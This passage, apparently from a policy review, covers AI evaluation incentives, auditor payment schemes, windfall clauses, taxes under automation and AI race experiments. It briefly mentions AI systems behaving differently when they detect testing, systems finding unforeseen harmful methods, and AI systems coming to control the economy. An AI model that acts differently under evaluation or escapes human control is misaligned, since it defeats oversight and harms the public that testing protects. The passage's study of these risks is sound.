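Strict liability would make the publication rule irrelevant in this model, because buyers who expect full compensation do not care how dangerous the product is. This result does not hold if the harm is more than the firm can pay.

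Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which protect companies from liability for what they report. They also favoured sharing general findings widely and giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. A safe harbour makes it less risky for a company to reveal bad news, but if it also shields the company from liability for the harm itself, it weakens the company's reason to prevent that harm.

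### Warnings that rivals also read

A published result can reach competitors as well as buyers. When Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, it warned the people who could repair them but also showed rivals what it could build. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds evidence of a danger and must decide whether to publish it.

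In Ding's numerical example, a fifth of evaluations find a danger, and 70 percent of those findings come from laboratories that are ahead in their research. A public warning cuts the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points because others can take precautions. If a rival responds by speeding up its own research, the chance rises by 4 points. The rival gains by speeding up only if it thinks the laboratory is at least 60 percent likely to be ahead.

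Laboratories that are ahead have more to lose from a faster rival, so they publish less often. The government might try to change this by paying for warnings.

| | Moderate reward | Large reward |
|---|---|---|
| Findings published by leading laboratories | 18% | 33% |
| Findings published by other laboratories | 28% | 50% |
| Warnings that make the rival speed up | 61% | 100% |
| Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 |

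The large reward leads to more warnings but makes an accident more likely. All these changes are small, because the chance of an accident starts at 3.6 percent and most evaluations find nothing.

Ding's model also allows a confidential report, which reaches fewer defenders than a public warning and cuts the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points instead of 3. When this option is added to the moderate reward, the share of public warnings that make the rival speed up falls from 61 to 8 percent. If the rival sped up more often than that, every leading laboratory would report confidentially, and a public warning would no longer suggest that the laboratory issuing it was ahead. The reward and the confidential option together lower the chance of an accident by 0.16 percentage points, more than six times as much as the reward alone.

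Ding's numbers also show that the effect of a duty to report could depend on who receives the reports. If every laboratory had to publish its findings, 70 percent of warnings would come from leaders, so the rival would always speed up. The chance of an accident would rise by 0.2 × (4 − 3), or 0.2 points. A duty to report every finding confidentially would lower it by 0.4 points. Both figures assume that the duty does not discourage testing, but Polinsky and Shavell would expect it to.

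### Evaluators chosen by the developer

A developer can make its results more believable by hiring an outside evaluator, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Dranove and Jin describe this conflict of interest in bond ratings, where the companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them. Defenders reply that the agencies are slow to downgrade bonds because they try to smooth ratings over the business cycle.

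Published results can be biased even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator has a 20 percent chance of passing a dangerous system by mistake, and the mistakes are independent. If a developer hires three evaluators and publishes only the most favorable result, a dangerous system gets a published pass about 49 percent of the time (1 − 0.8³). More competition between evaluators can make this worse by giving the developer more of them to try.

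Reputation does not always keep testers honest. Buyers can take years to tell an honest error from deliberate leniency, and the customers whose opinion matters to the tester may want leniency. American garages that check car exhausts can attract business with a reputation for easy passes, so many local authorities test the inspectors anonymously. Disclosing a conflict of interest can also backfire. Dranove and Jin cite research finding that people do not discount biased advice enough, and that advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have disclosed the conflict.

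Buyers could pay the evaluator instead. But information is hard to sell when others can get it free, for example by noticing a long line outside a well-reviewed restaurant. Evaluators also often need a developer's cooperation to test a model without its safeguards.

Stahl and Strausz (2017) give a reason to let sellers pay for certification. They find that a certifier earns more by selling to sellers than to buyers, and that this also makes the market more transparent, because buyers can then infer something from a missing certificate. But the certificates still need to be accurate, which is less likely if the evaluator is paid to find nothing wrong.

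### Training to the test

Developers can also get good test results without making a system safer in general. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models an evaluator that knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer trains for those and has no reason to work on anything else. This happens even if no test questions leak.

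Suppose ten kinds of failure matter and the evaluator can test for six of them. A developer that knows which six will neglect the other four. If the evaluator keeps its list private and draws tasks from it at random, a developer that thinks any of the ten might come up has a reason to work on all of them. An evaluator can therefore encourage work on dangers it does not know about, as long as the developer knows about them and thinks the evaluator might too.

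Each round of testing reveals more of the list. Truong and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the loss from narrow training when nothing is added to the list. After t rounds with k tasks each, out of F possible tasks, the limit as a share of its maximum is

kt / (kt + F)

With 400 possible tasks and 20 used each month, this reaches 20 percent after five months and 50 percent after twenty. Using fewer tasks slows the leak but makes the scores less reliable, since a quarter as many tasks roughly doubles the random error.

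The evaluator can recover by continually finding gaps in its list, for example from reports of failures in real use. Truong and colleagues simulated this using data on how 48 AI models had answered more than 13,000 exam questions. The loss kept growing unless the evaluator corrected its list, in which case the loss peaked and then fell. The worst policy was to publish every task and rarely update the list, which they say many benchmarks do.

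Outsiders cannot easily check whether private tests are fair or measure anything important. Private testing also gives developers no reason to work on dangers they have not thought of. A test is even less useful if the system behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, as Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*.

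### Paying auditors who prevent unsafe behaviour

*Both eyes open* (Bova and colleagues, 2024) argues that a government that tries to improve auditing by paying auditors a bounty for every unsafe company they catch can destroy the market for good auditing. In the paper's model, a high-quality auditor spends 1 unit more than a low-quality one and catches 60 percent of unsafe companies, while a low-quality auditor catches none. The government cannot tell them apart, but AI companies can, and may decide how careful to be after seeing which kind of auditor they have.

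Bova and colleagues compare the bounty with what they call vigilant incentives, where the government pays every auditor in advance and takes the money back if it discovers that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. The table shows what auditors earn, after subtracting the extra cost of quality, when each payment is 1.2.

| How companies behave | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
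|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The first row describes the situation where good auditing matters most. A good auditor deters companies from unsafe behaviour, so it has nobody to catch and earns no bounty. Auditors therefore learn to do poor work, and companies remain unsafe. Vigilant incentives pay good auditors for preventing unsafe behaviour and take the money back from auditors who do poor work.

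For this to work, the payment must be larger than the extra cost of quality divided by 1 − q², where q is the share of unsafe companies that a low-quality auditor catches. If the extra cost is 1, the payment must be above 1 when q is zero and above 1.33 when a low-quality auditor catches half of the unsafe companies.

In the second row, companies become safe whoever audits them, so poor auditors earn more than good ones, quality declines, and unsafe behaviour can return. In the third row, good auditing does not change what companies do, so auditors stop investing in it. Bova and colleagues consider this useful because it limits how much auditors slow companies down when the risk is low. A government inspecting companies directly at the same detection rate would deter more unsafe behaviour, but it would also keep punishing companies when society would benefit if they moved faster.

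The scheme also has practical problems. Taxpayers, developers or users must pay for it even when nothing goes wrong, and auditors may avoid work in which one mistake costs them their income. The benefits are smaller with about ten AI companies than with fifty, and only a few companies build the most capable systems. Most importantly, the scheme depends on the government discovering what an auditor missed. It might do so after a series of small accidents, but taking back a fee achieves little if the first visible failure is a catastrophe.

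### Licensed regulators and evaluators drawn by lot

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes a larger role for private bodies. A government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete for clients, for example by inventing cheaper ways to measure risk, but all of them would have to meet the government's targets. A regulator that failed to do so could lose its license.

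Hadfield and Clark's (2023) proposal in *Regulatory Markets* would let regulation draw on private expertise that governments lack. But companies would still choose and pay their regulator, so they might look for a lenient one, just as bond issuers might look for a lenient rating agency. The threat of losing its license would deter a regulator from being lenient only if the government could measure outcomes itself, which is difficult for rare disasters. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances.

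A government could instead assign evaluators at random and pay them from a common fund, as a trial with auditors of industrial plants in Gujarat, India, did. A developer could not then reward a lenient evaluator with more work, or try several evaluators and publish only the best result. In the earlier example, the chance that a dangerous system gets a pass would fall from 49 percent to 20 percent.

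Random assignment removes the reward for leniency, but an evaluator with a guaranteed fee can still save money by doing poor work. Somebody therefore has to check some of its results. Random assignment also requires enough qualified evaluators. If only two or three can test the most advanced systems, a developer can still seek favor with all of them by offering consulting contracts or jobs.

### Stating what a test assumes

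Even an independent evaluator's result can mislead if nobody knows what share of dangerous systems the test misses. In the opening example, a system that passes a test with an 80 percent detection rate has a 2.4 percent chance of being dangerous. If the test catches only 30 percent of dangerous systems, the chance is 8 percent, not much lower than the 10 percent before the test.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and have outside experts review them. For a system that already exists, developers would have to defend three claims:

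- They have considered every important way the system could cause harm.
- A system that fails the test task could not succeed at the dangerous task it represents.
- The testers got the system to show everything it can do.

Companies also use tests to predict whether their next system will be dangerous. They look for early warning signs, such as a weaker form of a dangerous ability. This works only if the warning signs always appear early enough for the company to stop.

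Barnett and Thiergart think developers could justify some of these assumptions for misuse by people, because experts can study what criminals or hostile states might try. They see no clear way to justify them for AI systems acting on their own, which might find methods no human has considered. No one can yet show that warning signs will appear early enough. Barnett and Thiergart would stop development if the justifications were inadequate.

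If applied strictly, the rule might therefore stop all work on the most advanced systems, which would give governments a strong reason to accept weak justifications. The experts reviewing these justifications would also need to be independent of the developer. Stating the assumptions would help a regulator judge how much confidence to place in a pass, but it would not make anyone pay for better tests.

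## Arguments about who should receive the gains and by what means

If a powerful AI system works safely, most of the profit goes to the shareholders of the company that built it, unless a law or a promise directs some of it elsewhere. Benefit sharing is any arrangement that passes gains from AI to people who don't own it. Its supporters give several reasons why these people deserve a share, and the reasons lead to different ways of distributing it.

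### Grounds for a claim on the gains

One argument for sharing the gains is that outsiders bear much of the risk. In the opening example, the 1 percent chance of disaster gives other people an expected loss of $19 billion, so they could reasonably ask for part of the company's $10 billion profit. But the whole profit would not cover that loss, and no one could be compensated after an extinction. The argument therefore supports making release safer at least as much as it supports payments.

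Another reason is that developers train their models on text, code and pictures that millions of people made. Nearly every invention builds on common knowledge, and inventors do not usually owe the public a dividend for it, but AI is unusual because it may compete with the people whose work went into it. Since nobody can tell how much one essay or program added to a model, this argument supports a payment to everyone better than it supports royalties to individuals.

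*The Windfall Clause* (O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) puts more weight on lost wages. If AI could do nearly every job better than people, many workers would be unemployable rather than temporarily out of work, and retraining would not help if AI learned the new job first. Experts disagree about how likely this is, but O’Keefe and colleagues think a modest chance is reason enough to prepare.

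They also expect AI to concentrate wealth. Fewer people own capital than work for wages, so a shift of income from wages to profits widens inequality. A few companies may also come to dominate AI, because serving another customer costs them little and a system can apply what it learns in one field to others. Great wealth brings political and cultural influence, which conflicts with the democratic idea that every citizen's view counts equally.

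The objection to concentrated power would remain even if everyone had enough to live on. A monthly payment would help a displaced worker without changing who controls AI, whereas shares with voting rights could also spread some of that control.

### The case for leaving gains with investors and customers

Suppose ten companies each invest $10 billion in a risky approach to AI. One earns $120 billion and the others lose everything, so investors as a group make 20 percent. The winner's $110 billion profit looks like a windfall in hindsight, but if investors had expected the government to take half of it, they would have expected to get back only $65 billion of their $100 billion and would not have invested.

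In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) divide profit into two parts. The normal return is the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile, given its risk. Anything above that is a rent, which a government can tax without discouraging the investment.

The government can tax only the rent by refunding losses at the same rate as it taxes gains. In the example, it would pay half of every company's costs and take half of the winner's revenue. Investors would put in $50 billion, get back $60 billion and still make 20 percent, and the government would gain $10 billion. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that this is difficult in practice. In the example, the government would have to pay $45 billion towards the costs of nine failed AI companies.

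Customers already receive part of the gains without any new policy. If an AI adviser is worth $100 a month to a user and competition keeps its price at $20, the user is $80 a month better off. But lower prices help people less if their wages also fall. If prices halve and a worker's income drops by 80 percent, the worker can buy only 40 percent as much as before. Prices may also stay high if one company dominates the market.

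### How a windfall clause would work

Under a windfall clause, the share of profits that a company gives away depends on how large they are relative to the world economy. O’Keefe and colleagues offer this scale as an illustration:

| Part of annual profit, as a share of world output | Share of that part the company gives away |
|---|---|
| First 0.1% | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
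| Above 10% | 50% |

A company earning 2 percent of world output would give nothing from the first 0.1 points, 1 percent of the next 0.9 points, and 20 percent of the last point:

0 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.209

The company would therefore give away 0.209 percent of world output, or about 10.5 percent of its profit. If world output were $100 trillion, the company would earn $2 trillion and give away $209 billion. That is a huge sum for a charity, but only about $26 for each of 8 billion people.

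The amount depends heavily on whether one company earns most of the profit. Two companies earning 1 percent of world output each would together give only $18 billion, even if they had displaced as many workers. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the 20 percent bracket. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06 percent of world output, too little to require any payment.

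A company might sign to win goodwill, attract researchers or reduce the risk that a government seizes its profits. Signing also costs little while a windfall is remote. O’Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Using a 10 percent discount rate, they put the expected cost at $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. (They multiply by 0.9 for each year. The usual method of dividing by 1.1 gives about $1.1 billion.)

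The cost rises steeply as a windfall gets closer. It would be about $207 billion for a company with a 10 percent chance of owing the same amount starting in ten years. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want companies to sign early.

Early signing also makes the promise easier to defend in court. Directors must act in the company's interest, and courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, require corporate gifts to be reasonable. As a guide, the courts use the limit on tax deductions for gifts, which is 10 percent of taxable income. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should consider the expected cost at signing, as it would with stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at about $100 million, and those options later brought him more than $5.3 billion. Directors who signed only when a windfall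 looked likely would have a weaker defence.

A company might still try to avoid paying. The contract should cover the whole corporate group, because the clause would be worthless if the company could move profits to a subsidiary. If the clause is a binding debt, the company could not legally empty its accounts by paying dividends first. It could sell its AI to a company that had not signed, but the sale price would count as profit.

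That last safeguard works only if the buyer pays a fair price. If the company sold its technology before anyone knew its value, or if its leading researchers left to start a new one, the clause would collect little. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim to have closed every loophole, and they are not very confident that companies should adopt the clause.

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause would mainly benefit managers. Suppose a chief executive owns 2 percent of a company that earns $2 trillion in profit. Without the clause, the executive's share is $40 billion. With the clause, an executive who could also direct the company's $209 billion donation would control about $245 billion and have more reason to race. An independent trust would prevent this, but O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting companies influence the spending to win their support.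 The objection becomes stronger as managers get more influence.

### What to tax as wages shrink

A windfall clause pays nothing if AI replaces workers without making any one company extraordinarily rich. Governments would then need other revenue, and most of them now rely heavily on taxing wages. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

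where α is the share of output that goes to owners of capital and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and workers receive 60 percent of output, the limit is 46 percent. If workers receive 10 percent, it is 9.5 percent. American taxes of all kinds raise about 25 percent of output, which a tax on wages alone could not match once workers' share fell below 29 percent. Output might have grown so much by then, however, that a small share of it would still be a large sum.

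Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption as wages shrink. They calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent could replace all current American taxes. Unlike a tax on investment returns, a steady consumption tax does not discourage saving, because it takes the same proportion whether people spend their money now or later. At a return of 5 percent a year, $1 grows to $7.04 in 40 years, but a 30 percent tax on each year's return reduces this to $3.96.

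*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, applies this distinction to AI. A tax on a household's robot cleaning service is a tax on consumption, while an annual tax on a factory's robots discourages investment. The distinction also applies to tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies usually measure use. A government could tax the tokens a family buys for entertainment but exempt those a drug company uses for research, as value-added taxes already do with business purchases.

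Some tax on capital may still be justified if evasion limits how much a consumption tax can raise. A robot tax might also encourage companies to develop technology that helps workers instead of replacing them, though only while workers still matter to production. Rents from land, radio spectrum, unique datasets or market dominance are good targets for taxation at any stage of automation if governments can identify them.

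Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage, in which AI systems own most capital and reinvest what they produce. A tax on human consumption would then leave most of the economy untaxed, and governments would have to tax the capital itself. Suppose AI-owned capital of 1,000 grows by 20 percent a year before tax. With logarithmic utility and people who discount the future at 4 percent a year, the best tax takes 4 percent of the capital after each year's growth. People receive 48 in the first year, and the capital still grows by 15.2 percent. An 8 percent tax would raise 96 in the first year but slow growth to 10.4 percent, and after about 16 years it would raise less each year than the lower tax. If extra consumption loses value faster than logarithmic utility implies, the best rate in their example is about 11 percent.

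Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asks why AI systems that controlled the economy would let people tax them. Weinzierl thinks that if people remained in control, taxing capital would be less radical than Korinek and Lockwood suggest, because most countries already tax dividends and corporate profits. Such taxes may help citizens accept the economic system as legitimate, a benefit that standard tax models leave out.

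Weinzierl also doubts that a universal basic income would be enough to help societies through mass job losses, and suggests subsidising meaningful but poorly paid work. Korinek and Lockwood cite research finding that tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook, such as social contact or a daily routine.

### Public shares and computing allowances

A government could also own part of the AI industry. Korinek and Lockwood favor public investment funds partly as insurance. If AI stalls, a fund earns a modest return, and if AI transforms the economy, the fund's shares are likely to rise just as revenue from wage taxes falls. (Korinek holds an unpaid position on an advisory council of Anthropic, which had no input into the paper.)

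A fund that buys shares at the market price takes nothing from investors, so it does not discourage them. But taxpayers must first provide the money, and they give up whatever else it could have bought. If the government demanded shares for free, it would be taxing the existing owners, and investors in the next new industry might fear the same treatment. Under universal basic capital, individuals would own the shares, and ownership could become concentrated again if many people sold theirs.

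Another option is to give everyone an allowance of computing power or AI use. It would help people from the first day, even if AI companies never made large profits. But people with no use for it would gain little unless they could sell it, which would make it much like a cash payment. Its cash value would also fall as computing became cheaper. If prices fell by 90%, an allowance worth $1,000 would be worth $100, although people could still do the same work with it.

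| Instrument | Who pays | When it pays | What it may distort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Shareholders of companies that signed | Only after enormous profits | Investment in those companies, and where they report profits |
| Tax on capital, computing hardware or robots | Owners, and workers if investment falls | From the start | Saving and investment |
| Tax on rents | Owners of scarce assets or dominant companies | When they earn more than a normal return | Little, if the government identifies rents correctly |
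| Tax on consumption, including household AI use | Consumers | From the start | Choices between taxed and untaxed goods |
| Public shares bought at market price | Taxpayers who fund the purchase | When the shares pay dividends or the fund sells them | The government's judgment as a regulator |
| Computing allowance | Taxpayers or AI companies | From the start | Who uses scarce computing power |

### Ownership when machines replace workers

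Consumption taxes can equalise spending but still leave a few families owning nearly everything. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, consider this the likely result of full automation. They begin with the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers. Extra tools are of little use without more people to use them, so as the rich accumulated more capital, each additional unit earned less and workers became more valuable. Once robots can do all the work, this limit on inequality disappears.

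They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They suggest that the figure for income might reach 0.95 if nearly all income came from capital. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in their homes, which would gain little from automation.

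Small differences in returns would then compound over generations. If one family has ten times as much wealth as another and earns 10 percent a year while the other earns 8, it will have 25 times as much after 50 years.

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a worldwide capital tax whose rate rises steeply with wealth. They accept that this would slow growth, but they want to spread power as well as income, and a flat consumption tax would not stop ownership from becoming concentrated. Their disagreement with Korinek and Lockwood is therefore partly about the purpose of sharing the gains. A tax on natural resources would slow growth less, but natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income, which limits the revenue.

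The tax would have to be worldwide because owners can invest elsewhere. If an investor with equal amounts in two countries starts putting all new investment into the one with the lower tax, then at a return of 5 percent a year, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about eight years. At a return of 100 percent, which Trammell and Patel consider as a case of very fast growth, this would take about seven months. A country that refused to join the tax might soon outgrow the others and become too powerful for them to punish.

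Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) argues that workers would earn almost none of the income only under narrow conditions. Either machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or new capital would have to remain profitable however much of it already existed. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes old machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a return of 3 percent, new machines must always earn 33 percent a year. Otherwise, investment levels off and workers keep part of the income.

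While workers still earn wages, a tax on capital could hurt them. Suppose savers insist on a return of 4 percent after tax. With a 20 percent tax on returns, investments must earn 5 percent before tax, so people invest less until returns rise that far. In a standard model where capital always earns a third of output and never wears out, wages fall by 10.6 percent. Workers lose 7 percent of the original output but the tax raises only 6 percent of it, so they would be worse off even if they received all the revenue.

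This result depends on savers cutting back as soon as their return falls below 4 percent. If they keep saving about as much, owners bear more of the tax. The result also does not apply to the end point that Trammell and Patel describe, where almost no wages remain. A broad capital tax therefore looks riskier for workers during the transition than after it. In Forethought's interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell discusses how to measure whether capital is becoming able to reproduce itself, which could help governments tell when that end point is near.

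*Dos Capital* objects that Trammell and Patel rely on unstated assumptions that are unlikely to hold. Their forecast holds only if the world is stable enough for families to pass down wealth for generations. If governments or AI systems stopped respecting property rights, today's shareholdings would matter little.

### Claims across borders

The arguments from shared risk and common knowledge apply to foreigners as much as to citizens, but national taxes mostly benefit the country that collects them. Poor countries may also lose their main way of catching up. They have grown faster than rich ones partly by importing machines and know-how that made their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to end this catch-up growth, leaving each country's income roughly in proportion to the capital it started with.

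A worldwide scheme would need a rule for dividing the money. If the $209 billion from the windfall clause were split equally among 193 countries, each would get about $1.1 billion. That is $108,000 per person in a country of 10,000 people and 77 cents per person in a country of 1.4 billion. Giving every person an equal share would avoid this disparity, but a scheme might also favor poorer people. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the choice open.

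*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford paper, combines three aims: redistributing money, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. The last two can conflict. If criminals have a 0.1 percent chance per year of stealing a dangerous model from each institution that holds a copy, the chance of at least one theft is 0.5 percent a year with five institutions and 4.9 percent with fifty.

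Transferring money can spread the gains without spreading copies of the model. Online access also avoids spreading copies, and it lets the developer block dangerous requests. But the developer or its government could cut off a whole country during a dispute, so recipients have a reason to want their own models and computers. Countries could freely share narrow systems, such as those for diagnosing disease, and restrict the most dangerous general-purpose ones, but recipients would then depend on others for the systems likely to produce the largest gains.

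Sharing access could also make people safer if countries accepted safety rules in return, as in the bargain that *IAEA Solution* models. The benefit would have to outweigh the added risk of theft or misuse.

### Whether sharing slows the race

Sharing the gains might make developers more careful, because winning matters less if the winner gives part of them away. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that companies in a race often gain by joining a windfall clause, and that they join more often when the race is more dangerous. The companies in this model also rarely want to withdraw once they learn how capable their rivals are.

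The effect of sharing the gains on safety depends on how much rivals value what the winner gives away. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, five teams with no information about capabilities, μ equal to 2 and full enmity face a 60 percent chance of disaster. If the winner gives half of the prize to causes that every team values as much as its own profit, losing becomes half as good as winning, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent. If the teams care nothing for those causes, the chance stays at 60 percent, because the gift reduces what a winner would lose in a disaster by as much as it reduces the reward for winning.

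Under O'Keefe and colleagues' scale, a company earning 2 percent of world output would give away about a tenth of its profit. Even if every team valued the gift fully, the chance of disaster would fall only to about 55 percent. Sharing had a stronger effect in the opening example, where the company could also lose its existing assets.

Gan's model of three racing labs also suggests that sharing gains with the public would do less than a common rule to make labs willing to delay. Without sharing, a lab would accept a month's delay only if the delay cut the monthly hazard by at least 8.25 percentage points. That threshold would fall to 5.75 points if the winner had to give half of the commercial prize to the public. If the labs split the whole prize equally among themselves, it would fall to 0.75 points, still three times the threshold under a common rule.

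Sharing the gains could speed up deployment if the people who receive the money also influence the pace. Suppose a government owns a tenth of the company in the opening example, and its citizens would suffer 4 percent of the harm that the company cannot pay for. The government expects its shares to gain $0.9 billion from release and its citizens to suffer $0.76 billion of harm, so it favors release, even though the expected loss to the world as a whole is $10 billion. It would oppose release if its stake were below about 8.4 percent.

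A government that had lost most of its tax revenue from wages might also need AI dividends to pay for pensions and hospitals, which would make it harder for that government to order a pause. A fund owned by everyone in the world that counted all the harm would reject the release, but no such fund exists.

A government fund's incentives would also depend on which shares it held. A fund that owned part of only one developer would profit if that developer beat its rivals, while a fund with equal stakes in all of them would gain little when one overtook another. It might still profit if they all moved faster, though. Giving up its voting rights would not remove the temptation to speed them up, because the government could still relax the safety rules the companies must follow.

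## Experiments on racing, auditing and cash payments

Models of racing assume that developers take more risks when a rival is close, and models of testing assume that auditors try to please whoever pays them. Arguments about sharing the gains often depend on whether people who receive money stop working. Researchers have tested versions of all three ideas on people, but with small stakes or in settings far from AI.

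### A race between pairs of people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who went further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned a few points each round, and more for an unsafe choice.

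Only the winner of the race risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

The table shows how many points a player could expect to earn in a nine-round race, the average length under these rules.

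| Maximum risk | Both always play safe | Both always play unsafe | One unsafe round against a rival who always plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

One unsafe round is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe, and it carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback even when the maximum risk is at its highest setting. Raising the maximum risk therefore makes racing much more harmful when both players do it, but barely reduces the temptation to edge ahead of a careful rival.

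Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected choices in a separate gambling task to be related to how often people played unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, people in both groups played unsafe 56 percent of the time, and their gambling choices did not predict how they played.

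The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. This group played unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from the other groups was barely statistically significant, and the groups also differed in nationality. About 69 percent of the 10 percent group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference was no longer significant in an analysis that adjusted for nationality and the pairing of players.

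The better-known findings are exploratory, because Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed. The clearest is that people tended to copy their rivals. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Someone who would play unsafe half the time after a rival's safe move would therefore do so about 70 percent of the time after an unsafe one.

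This fits Fudenberg and Koh's account of firms that hold back only while their rivals do. But some pairs may have contained two risk-takers, which would produce the same pattern without any copying. In an analysis that allowed for each pair's general level of risk-taking, the link for players who had just played safe was less than half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe. But after playing unsafe themselves, players were more likely to do so again if they were ahead. Across all rounds, being behind had no clear link with unsafe play. Because unsafe moves are faster, habitual risk-takers tend to be ahead, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the player's habits.

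The experiment cannot show that competition causes unsafe development, because every player had a rival. A fairer test would compare these players with people who develop the technology alone. The setback also hurt only the winner, whereas in most models of AI races a disaster hurts everyone. Players who were behind risked nothing by playing unsafe unless they went on to win or tie, so the rules gave them a reason to gamble. Domingos and Han suggest later experiments should test monitoring, binding commitments and coordinated slowdowns, which would be more informative about policy.

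### Language models in the same race

Researchers sometimes use language models as cheap stand-ins for people in experiments. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, tried this with the race by having each of seven models play against a copy of itself.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
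| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human average, but the model and the people played differently. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, but it was little help in predicting what GPT-5.4-nano did. People also differed from each other much more than runs of the same model did. When the researchers sorted human play into four styles, 39 percent of people fell into the most cautious one, compared with 99 percent of GPT-5-nano's runs.

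The level of risk affected some models' choices far more than it affected people's. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent.

The wording of the prompt mattered even more. Pham and colleagues gave several models a sentence describing how much risk their company's executive liked to take. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A government that used language models to predict how companies would race could therefore get almost any answer by changing the model or the prompt.

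A model may also choose a move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The seven models may have understood the game much better. The researchers call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they used.

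### Who pays the auditor

The evidence on auditing is much stronger, because it comes from real auditors doing their normal work. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories in some polluting industries to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution. The factories chose the auditors and paid them directly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

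- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit in the first year. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random fifth of the measurements without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, they paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the more accurate half of the auditors and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

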